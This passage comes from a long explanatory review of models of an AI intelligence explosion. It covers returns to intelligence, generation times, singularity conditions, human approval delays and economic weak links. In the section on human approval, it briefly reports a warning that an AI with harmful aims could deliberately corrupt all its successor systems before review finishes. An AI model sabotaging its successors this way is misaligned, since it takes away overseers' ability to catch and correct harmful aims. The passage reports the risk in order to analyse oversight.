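A smarter planner could also allocate resources better, but the gain can't exceed the gap between the present allocation and the best feasible one. If a haulage firm's lorries run half empty on average, a perfect schedule would fill them and double the freight they carry, but more intelligence couldn't improve the schedule any further.

The gains from better prediction are limited in a similar way. If a bakery throws away a tenth of its bread, a perfect forecast of demand would at most save that bread and recover the sales the bakery loses on days when it runs out. A perfect forecast may also be impossible. Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.

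Deciding faster saves only the time spent deciding. A firm that spends a month approving a factory and eleven months building it gains at most one month by deciding instantly. A better decision might stop the firm from building the wrong factory.

A limited improvement in allocation can permanently raise the growth rate. In the AK economy, with saving at 25% and depreciation at 5%, doubling output per unit of capital from a third to two-thirds raises growth from about 3% to about 12%. But growth doesn't keep accelerating, because the planner can close the gap to the best allocation only once.

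The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvements hardly matter. The comparison suits allocation better than discovery, because inventions can repeatedly change what the best allocation can achieve. A new kind of lorry, for example, changes how much freight the best schedule can carry. The laws of physics presumably set a final limit on output, but it could be far above what the economy produces now.

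Choosing research directions has elements of both. Suppose one of ten approaches to a problem will work and a laboratory can test one a year. If it picks them at random, it needs 5.5 years on average. An AI that could rule out eight of them beforehand would cut this to 1.5 years, and one that could always identify the right approach would cut it to one year. Intelligence can therefore speed up this search by at most a factor of 5.5. With a thousand approaches the maximum is about 500, so good judgement can help more when the list is longer. A smarter researcher might also think of an approach that isn't on the list, and these limits don't apply to that gain.

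AI's own intelligence may level off before it gets near perfect judgement. Ord mentions several possible ceilings, including the best performance neural networks can reach with a given amount of compute and the lack of training data on skills that people can't put into words. He concludes that different intelligence explosions could stop at different levels.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that output levels off as intelligence increases, because somebody or something has to carry out the decisions. They use the word "effector" for anything that physically changes the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, but even perfect intelligence can only bring them to their physical limits. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about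 AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball player, who would still miss balls that were out of reach or too fast even with an infinitely better brain.

The model combines a physical input, P, and an intelligence input, I, in the usual formula:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on the physical input, and ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ. Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, doubling intelligence raises output by 36%. A tenfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by 2.1 and a thousandfold increase by 2.8. The limit is 2.83, however much intelligence grows. Wages also level off once AI has taken over all the intelligence work. The remaining workers supply the physical input, and extra AI adds less and less to what they produce.

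The ceiling is uncertain because nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu take the value of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing. In the same example, a σ of 0.9 would put the ceiling at 512 times initial output, and a σ above 1 would remove it.

The ceiling also applies only while the physical input stays fixed. Kording and Marinescu defend this assumption by noting that the cost of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months, whereas capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024. This is a good reason to treat P as fixed for a few years. Over two decades, however, capital growing at 3.4% a year would double, and so would the ceiling if physical labour kept pace. The ceiling would rise faster if AI designed better robots or ran the factories that made them. Growiec and colleagues' hardware–software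 model has nearly the same form, but output keeps growing because the economy keeps building hardware.

The intelligence input measures the amount of work done that needs no physical presence, such as writing text, rather than how smart the AI is. The AI part of it depends on computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. A system that had better ideas would count only as a larger quantity of the same work. The model therefore explains well why cheap cognitive work runs into physical limits, but it can't show what happens when a smarter AI finds a way round them.

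Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Two future Nobel laureates failed to qualify for a famous study of gifted children because their IQ scores were too low. Information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, and Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time.

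All of this is consistent with saturation, but none of it is strong evidence that saturation would hold for superhuman AI. Human IQs cover a narrow range, and pay depends on much besides ability. The chatbot data measure what an early assistant adds to a job that a person still does. Kording and Marinescu also cite the falling productivity of research. Ideas did get harder to find while the number of researchers grew, but that does not show what smarter researchers would have found.

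### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. Extra intelligence achieves little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence severely in the short run, but over time he expects AI to find ways around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals. He rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add almost nothing.

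Amodei applies this to biology, where he thinks more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He expects powerful AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. He argues mainly that insight has been the scarce input, because the same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets, and many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes.

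These examples make high returns plausible, but they come from looking back at successes. A discovery that seems obvious afterwards may have been one of many ideas that looked equally promising at the time. Successful researchers may also keep succeeding partly because they attract funding and talented colleagues. Amodei also calls his predictions guesses.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a formula. (Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation many models of the research loop use, is a different economist.) Benjamin Jones separates two things that people often combine when they talk about powerful AI, namely how good machines are at their research tasks and what share of the tasks they do. For a typical field he puts the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about ½, which makes the speed of research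 the harmonic mean of the output of its *n* tasks:

progress ∝ n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

A very large r removes one term from the sum but leaves the others unchanged, so the slow tasks dominate. If a laboratory spends its budget as well as it can, each group of tasks has the same share of the sum as of the budget. People account for about two-thirds of research spending, and machines, materials and buildings for the rest. If everything in that last third became infinitely productive, a third of the sum would disappear and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on people, which would speed up progress by another factor of 1.5, so infinite machine intelligence would make progress 2.25 times as fast in total.

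The same reasoning gives the effect of AI that takes over more tasks.

| Work in which AI becomes infinitely productive | Initial share of spending on all other work | Progress multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| The same, plus 25% of people's research tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| The same, plus 50% of people's research tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
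| The same, plus 90% of people's research tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

However intelligent AI is, a tenfold acceleration is therefore possible only if it takes over about half of the research tasks people do now. This is consistent with Amodei, who imagines a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, including directing experiments. His results differ from Jones's mainly because Jones leaves open how much of the work AI can take over.

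The multiples depend heavily on the elasticity of ½. That figure comes partly from an earlier study of how people's contributions combine in hundreds of research fields, so the study is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is a fair argument against expecting much from one improved tool, but it is less persuasive about a general researcher, because a smarter AI could also do more of the tasks. Jones mentions a version of the model in which machines take over each task once they do it more cheaply than people. In that version, greater intelligence would move research down the table instead of leaving it at 2.25.

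### Where to use genius

If exceptional intelligence is scarce, its contribution also depends on which questions it is applied to. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty. Geniuses can create new knowledge, but this costs more the further a question is from anything already known.

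For example, a bakery that knows the right baking times at 200 and 240 degrees can estimate the time at 220 quite well, because it has a known answer on either side. At 260 degrees it has to extrapolate. Both temperatures are 20 degrees from the nearest known answer, but if baking times vary like a random walk, the variance of the estimate is twice as large at 260, so a genius would add more there. Agrawal and colleagues likewise find that when geniuses are scarce, they should work mainly at the edges of a field, not on the gaps between known answers.

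If AI supplies genius cheaply, Agrawal and colleagues expect human geniuses to specialise at first in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If AI becomes nearly as efficient as these geniuses, it could displace routine workers entirely, because firms could get answers instead of settling for estimates.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising an article by Agrawal and Gans, writes that the supply of genius may exceed demand in the short run. A proposal can be convincing on paper and still fail because of poor data or the way people respond to it, so firms would have to run pilots and tests before acting on it.

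### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the central question about an intelligence explosion was the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI developer can invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These produce more thinking, which can be used to improve the computers and algorithms again.

Yudkowsky complained that earlier work had produced formulas for rapid economic growth but had hardly tried to formalise Good's argument about intelligence. He didn't supply a finished equation either, but he proposed that researchers write down curves showing how much further improvement a given investment would produce. Each side in the debate could then state precisely which explanations it thought past observations had ruled out.

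The evolution of the human brain shows why such evidence is hard to interpret. Natural selection favours a larger brain only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it needs. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because better wiring made the tissue more useful. He cautions that this doesn't directly show how intelligence increases with brain size. The inference also depends on how easily our ancestors could get the extra energy, because a richer diet could have supported larger brains without making additional tissue any more useful.

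### Intelligence has no agreed unit

A curve of returns to intelligence requires a scale for intelligence, and researchers haven't agreed on one. According to Ord, some define intelligence as the range of things a system can do, while others, including Chollet, define it as how efficiently the system learns to do them. Even if everyone ranked AI systems in the same order, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them on the scale.

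Chess has a widely used scale, the Elo rating, but it doesn't settle this. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a human champion whose strength never changes, and gains 40 points a year. Leaving out draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of beating the champion | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
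| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same improvement in play is linear when measured in Elo points, exponential when measured in the odds of winning, and close to its ceiling when measured in the share of games won. So a claim that intelligence has diminishing returns, or that it is growing exponentially, means little without a stated scale of measurement.

Whether intelligence grows super-exponentially can depend on the scale used to measure it. If one measure goes from 2 to 4, 16 and 256 in successive years and keeps squaring each year, it will eventually overtake any exponential. Its logarithm to base 2 goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

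Whether a singularity occurs depends less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one reaches infinity at a certain date, the other does too. But the odds of winning a game can grow without bound while the share of games won can't exceed 100%, so those two measures aren't similar. Likewise, if an AI's error rate falls to zero, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, even though it has only started getting every answer right. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that appears in one set of coordinates and disappears in another. The efficiency of AI software could also become infinite while AI remained poor at work whose quality is hard to check automatically.

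The ceilings in the saturation models don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence, as long as unlimited intelligence on one scale is also unlimited on the other. With infinite intelligence, output in the Kording and Marinescu example is still 2.83 times its initial level, and research in the first Jones example is still 2.25 times as fast. The rate at which output approaches the ceiling does depend on the scale. An elasticity of 0.6 between physical inputs and intelligence has no definite meaning until "twice as much intelligence" is defined.

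The unit of intelligence matters less in a feedback loop if researchers measure the loop's input and output. Suppose 10% more research makes AI 5% more intelligent on some scale, which leads to 12% more research. On a scale that squares every score, AI becomes about 10% more intelligent, but 10% more research still leads to 12% more. In practice, Jones suggests comparing AI with people by the number of correct solutions each produces per dollar. This works for tasks where somebody can count the correct solutions, but is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where a good decision may take years to recognise.

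## How long each round of improvement takes

In the standard equation for the research loop, every improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company must design, train and test a new model before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop its generation time, by analogy with population growth and epidemics. He argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

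### Infinity with instant feedback

Ord begins with the case in which feedback is instant. He replaces the power law kA^q with any function f that links AI's capability, A, to its rate of improvement:

dA/dt = f(A)

At a given level of A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Suppose dA/dt = f(A). Growth is singular, meaning A reaches infinity in finite time, if f stays above zero and the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity is finite. If f(A) = A², A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the integral is ½, so A reaches infinity after six months. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite and growth is exponential.

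Some functions fall between these two cases. With dA/dt = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so A remains finite at every date. Starting from 2, A is about 7 after one year, 170 after two, a million after three and 3 × 10¹⁶ after four. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found nearly the same case and noticed that squaring the logarithm restores the singularity. With dA/dt = A(log A)², again starting from 2, A reaches infinity after 1.4 years.

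Ord suggests that A log A could arise if A counts AI researchers and each works slightly better with more colleagues to learn from. He accepts that crowding, or ideas becoming harder to find, could easily push growth out of this narrow range. So with instant feedback, super-exponential growth would usually be singular.

### Rounds that take time

Many feedback loops move in steps. If a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. The steps in AI development can last months or years. If every round takes the same time, the equation becomes

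A after the round = A before the round + f(A before the round)

With f(A) = A² and one round a year, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and then ten trillion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A doesn't become infinite in finite time, because only a finite number of rounds finish by any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any f and any fixed round length, even one second.

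Ord then lets the rounds differ in length. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their improvements must add up without limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and the second the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary because a finite number of finite improvements never adds up to infinity, and extra rounds don't help if the improvements have a finite total.

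The first condition is very sensitive to how quickly the rounds shorten. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, add up to an infinite time. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the early rounds are almost the same length, but the total is about 101 years. Ord combines the first schedule with enormous improvements, where each round multiplies A by 2^A, and the second with tiny ones, where round n adds 1/n to A. Only the second process is singular. Yet if both start at A = 1, the first raises A to about 10⁶²⁰ in just over two years, while the second takes about 63 years to raise it to 100. The theorem determines whether growth is singular, which can be a poor guide to its speed.

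A shrinking doubling time doesn't guarantee a singularity either. In the example with yearly rounds, the average doubling time falls from 7.6 months in the first round to 1.1 months in the fourth, even though the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training. Even with those reports, nobody could confirm a singularity from a limited period of data, because both conditions depend on every future round.

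### Computers that speed up their own design

Generation times shrink naturally if AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which AI does all the work behind Moore's Law. Suppose the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

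2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so both of Ord's conditions hold and speed reaches infinity at year 4.

Solomonoff's original model, published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes the cost of the machines. In the model, computing costs halve every four years if the research community keeps its initial size, and every two years once AI has doubled it. A fixed annual budget buys AI researchers, and falling costs let it buy more each year. If the first year's budget could buy as many AI researchers as there are people in the field, research capacity becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21. Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations had broken down, but he thought research capacity would very likely grow at least a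 hundredfold within the 11 years of the middle case.

In Solomonoff's equations, AI researchers become more numerous, whereas in Ord's version they become faster. This difference affects how long each round takes, because extra researchers shorten a round only if they can divide the work.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled computers that produce knowledge at a rate set by their total power and become more powerful as knowledge grows. He was surprised to find that a singularity occurred even if computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. If it grew in direct proportion, progress was only exponential. Moravec's equations are continuous, but the result carries over to separate rounds. Suppose the first round takes a year. If machines of the *n*th generation are n² times as fast, infinitely many rounds take about 1.6 years in total,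 but if they are only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

### A three-month minimum

Ord considers it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. The table shows what happens to the four-year example if every round takes at least three months.

| Years since the start | Doublings without a minimum | Doublings with a three-month minimum | Growth with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
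| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3.75 | 4 | 4 | 16 times |
| 4 | infinitely many | 5 | 32 times |
| 5 | | 9 | 512 times |
| 7 | | 17 | 131,072 times |

The two paths are identical until the fourth doubling. The path with the minimum round time then settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. This growth is exponential because each round doubles speed. Growth would become linear if each round instead added a fixed amount of speed. It would remain super-exponential, though still without a singularity, if each round multiplied speed by a larger factor than the last.

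A minimum time per round prevents a singularity, but that might make little difference to people living through the improvements. Suppose computers can improve a millionfold, or 20 doublings, before they reach some limit. They get there just before year 4 without the minimum and before year 8 with it, a delay of less than four years. Ord makes the related point that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress and many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

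### From seconds to decades

Whether such a minimum exists depends on which part of AI the loop improves. In Ord's examples, an AI can redesign its scaffold (the program that supplies a model with tools and instructions) in seconds, but improving pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades.

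The fastest loops also change the least. An AI that kept rewriting its scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Ord expects AI to shorten the slower loops considerably, but he thinks each contains steps that take a minimum time. His view is a judgement about engineering, since the theorem doesn't determine how short a round can become.

If he is right, an intelligence explosion would have four phases. At first, people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time stops falling, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI levels off as it approaches a limit to its capability. The last two phases follow this pattern if each round improves AI by roughly the same percentage.

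Only the second phase, when the rounds are getting shorter, is super-exponential, and it doesn't have to produce most of the improvement. In the millionfold example, speed grows 16-fold during this phase and about 65,000-fold afterwards. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't ignite an intelligence explosion, stressing the word "probably".

### Overlapping rounds

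AI companies start each round before finishing the last, since researchers keep working while a model trains. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which predates Ord's paper, concludes that training would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

The note starts from an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To halve the length of the whole round, a company must also halve the training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. The extra doubling makes acceleration take about 20% longer.

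Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of the note's simulations, software would reach infinity in 5 months if no retraining were needed. With retraining, it takes 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. A leading company's training run took roughly 100 days in early 2025.

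Software can still reach infinity in these simulations because the company retrains its AI continuously, so it can use better algorithms without waiting for a new training run to finish. The 20% estimate is similarly based on the assumption that training times can keep halving. Ord agrees that AI could make training faster but expects there to be a minimum training time.

Overlapping the runs wouldn't remove such a floor. If a company started a three-month run every week, it would eventually get a new model each week and its progress would look almost continuous, but each model would still rely on research by models at least three months older. Ord points out that a fixed delay also rules out a singularity in a continuous equation. Li and colleagues draw on his paper and prove this for their own version of the research loop.

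Growth in that version is still very fast. In the long run, the number of times AI has doubled in efficiency is multiplied by about λ/β, the returns to research, during each delay. If the returns are 1.4 and the delay is three months, an AI that has doubled ten times will, a year later, have doubled nearly forty times in total. This is much faster than 16-fold annual growth because each round brings a larger improvement than the last.

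Li and colleagues also show that progress can reach a singularity even when it comes in separate steps. In their main model, new ideas arrive one at a time, after random waits that get shorter on average as AI improves. Each idea raises efficiency by some percentage. If the returns to research exceed 1, infinitely many ideas are certain to arrive within a finite time. As the ideas become smaller and more frequent, the model approaches the standard equation. Dividing progress into steps therefore doesn't prevent a singularity unless there is a minimum delay between steps.

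Fast loops can make the slow ones more productive. If constant changes to the scaffold helped researchers make each quarter's model three times as capable as the last, instead of twice, annual growth would rise from 16-fold to 81-fold but remain exponential. Only a fast loop that could keep improving AI without waiting for a slow one would escape the limit.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different model. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. In his model this number, R, compares how strongly better AI raises research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More researchers or compute can speed this up, but the rate of amplification can't exceed

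ln R / τ

where τ is the time an improvement takes to return as better research. With an R of 2, an extra 1% of efficiency becomes at most about 2% after one cycle and 4% after two. A company that wants to go faster has to shorten the cycle or raise R.

Burtsev adds that rival companies' loops can amplify each other. If two similar companies each have an R of 0.7, improvements would die out in either one alone. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published research or shared tools, the combined R is 1.1 and improvements grow.

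### Adding human approval

People can also set a minimum time for each round by requiring their approval of each model before it may work on the next. The generation time is then the machine's time plus theirs. As with other human decisions, waiting for people slows growth more as the AI gets faster. A one-month approval adds 4% to a two-year round but a third to a three-month round. In the three-month example, it cuts annual growth from 16-fold to 8-fold, and a six-month approval cuts it to about 2.5-fold.

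Requiring an approval of any fixed length in each round rules out a singularity, but if the approval is short, progress may still be too fast to manage. Even if the AI's own work took no time, month-long approvals would allow twelve rounds a year. If each round doubled capability, capability would grow 4,096-fold in that year. A company could also put more improvements into each round to reduce the number of approvals it needed.

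One restriction Ord mentions, pausing whenever AI reaches certain levels of capability, would avoid this problem. A six-month pause after every tenfold gain would hold growth below about 100-fold a year, however fast the AI worked between pauses and however the company divided the work into rounds. Regulators would need an agreed measure of capability to enforce the pauses.

Reviewers affect the size of the improvements as well as their timing. In Burtsev's model, R depends on the share of potential gains that survive testing, review and integration into the next system. If R is 1.2 and reviewers reject improvements that make up a quarter of the gains, R falls to 0.9 and the effects of improvements fade. Burtsev notes that people can stay in the loop without weakening it much if they assess and integrate the AI's work efficiently.

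A company might try to avoid the delay of human review by letting a new model start work on its successor before the review was finished. Ord warns that one AI with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. If reviewers found such aims in the new model after that work had begun, they would have to reject the successor too.

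## Slow tasks, scarce compute and physical limits

Even if AI could complete each round of improvement quickly, the economy might grow only moderately. More thinking by AI adds little to output when production also depends on something that grows slowly, such as human labor for tasks machines can't do, a laboratory's supply of computers or a country's land. Governments and customers may also slow the adoption of machines that already work.

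### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, expand. Suppose machines make bread ten times cheaper but a haircut still takes a barber half an hour. People buy a little more bread but spend less on it in total, and a larger share of their income goes to haircuts. Further progress in baking then hardly raises living standards. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, to automation.

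In their model, output depends on many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution σ between them is below 1. Machines, K, and workers, L, each spread evenly over the tasks they do, and *u* is the share of tasks left to people. If σ is ½, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task. Each machine task gets K/(1 − u) machines and each human task gets L/u workers, so

Y = 1 / ((1 − u)²/K + u²/L)

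As K grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and output approaches L/u². If people do half the tasks, no number of machines can raise output above four units per worker. For other values of σ below 1, the ceiling is L × (1/u)^(1/(1−σ)).

Spending also shifts to the slow tasks. With one machine per worker and half the tasks automated, machine work and human work each earn half of income. With nine machines per worker, output per worker rises from 2 to 3.6, but machine work earns only a tenth of income because it has become cheap. If machines then take over half of the remaining human tasks, output per worker rises to 8 and each share returns to half. These opposing effects could help explain why labour's share of income stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century despite continual automation.

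Long-run growth depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do. If they take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling on output rises by about 2% a year indefinitely. When Aghion and colleagues simulate a path like this, machines end up doing almost everything, but growth settles near 2% and people still earn about two-thirds of income.

If machines instead take over 1% of the original tasks each year, humans have none left after a century. With plentiful machines, growth starts at 2%, reaches about 4% when humans still do half the tasks and 23% when they do a tenth, and exceeds 30% in the last eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise expect most of the growth to come late, because the last tasks to be automated are the last bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues concede that economists know too little about how automation proceeds to say which assumptions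 are right.

### Singularities despite slow tasks

Economists call these essential tasks weak links. Aghion and colleagues nevertheless find several routes to explosive growth. If AI does every production task and technology keeps improving at a steady rate, growth speeds up without limit, though output stays finite at every date. If AI does every research task, output becomes infinite at a finite date as long as β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below 1.

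Partial automation can be enough for a singularity if σ is 1 or more. Suppose σ is exactly 1, β is ½, and machines do half the tasks in both production and research. A singularity then occurs if doubling the level of technology would raise output by more than 41% with the same machines and workers. If σ is below 1, AI has to take over every task.

In another route to a singularity, a superintelligence improves its own thinking without limit, but output grows without limit only if it can also improve physical work without limit. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and thermodynamics restricts further gains. This is a good argument against a singularity but a weaker one against fast growth, because an automated economy could keep building power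 stations.

Aghion and colleagues also describe how AI could discourage research. Suppose each invention needs one step that a machine can do and another that only a person can do. If AI makes the first step almost instant, new products replace one another so quickly that nobody can earn back the cost of the human step, and research slows or stops. Public funding or an AI that can do both steps could prevent this.

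### Simulated growth with weak links

Charles Jones, who introduced the usual idea production function, has since tried to measure how much weak links mattered in the past. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating further tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as fast.

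These estimates rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks machines had done in each industry and year. If automation was only half as fast as measured, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending and nothing else changes, output multiplies by

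(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American output, so with σ at ½, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. If cognitive work that AI could take over makes up a third of output, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. But these calculations leave displaced workers and equipment idle. If these moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by another half, and the total gain with σ at 0.3 would be nearly 80%.

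Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows workers to move to the tasks AI hasn't automated. If AI cheaply automates 90% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is ½, output rises a hundredfold, which means average growth of 30% a year if the change takes about 17 years. This assumes unlimited AI labour. If AI raised the work done on each task only tenfold, output couldn't rise more than tenfold.

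Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to further automation. Machines improve at the pace of private business as a whole in one version and at the much faster pace of the computer industry in the other.

| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
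| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long run, if human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish | 19% a year | infinite income by about 2060 |
| Long run, if 3% of tasks always need people | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year |

At the slower pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its earlier trend. For about 75 years, growth looks the same whether machines eventually do all tasks, nearly all or 97% of them, so decades of moderate growth would be poor evidence against a later explosion.

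The long-run figure of 19% is very uncertain. It comes from the formula Φn/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth of 1% and Φ, the strength of the feedback, is 0.95. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, a Φ of 0.98 would give 49%, and any Φ above 1 would give an explosion.

The simulation also applies the same automation process to goods and research, so it excludes an AI that automates AI research long before it can cut hair. Most writers on the research loop expect automation to happen in that order. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones's work, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on earlier automation than Jones expects.

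Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to the weight economists put on weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of them. His main historical example, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2%.

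Erdil and Besiroglu accept that most new technologies leave growth unchanged, but they consider AI that can replace workers a special case, because investment could then expand labour as well as capital. Computers never made that possible, so the history of computing is better evidence about AI that does some of the work than about AI that does all of it.

### Compute for experiments

Compute for experiments may be a weak link in AI research itself. If research labour and compute are complements, adding AI researchers without more compute eventually achieves almost nothing.

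In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model a loop that improves only software, with compute fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, is above 1, the loop explodes under the usual condition, λ greater than β. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

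They estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. This method gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

Useful experiments may have to grow as AI models do, so Whitfill and Wu also measure a company's research compute by how many training runs it could support at the size of the company's latest models. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that experiments and researchers can't substitute for each other at all.

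A hypothetical example shows that the same data can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. That looks like an elasticity of 2. But if its largest model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's pay. The company hasn't replaced any experiments with researchers despite the higher cost, which looks like an elasticity of zero.

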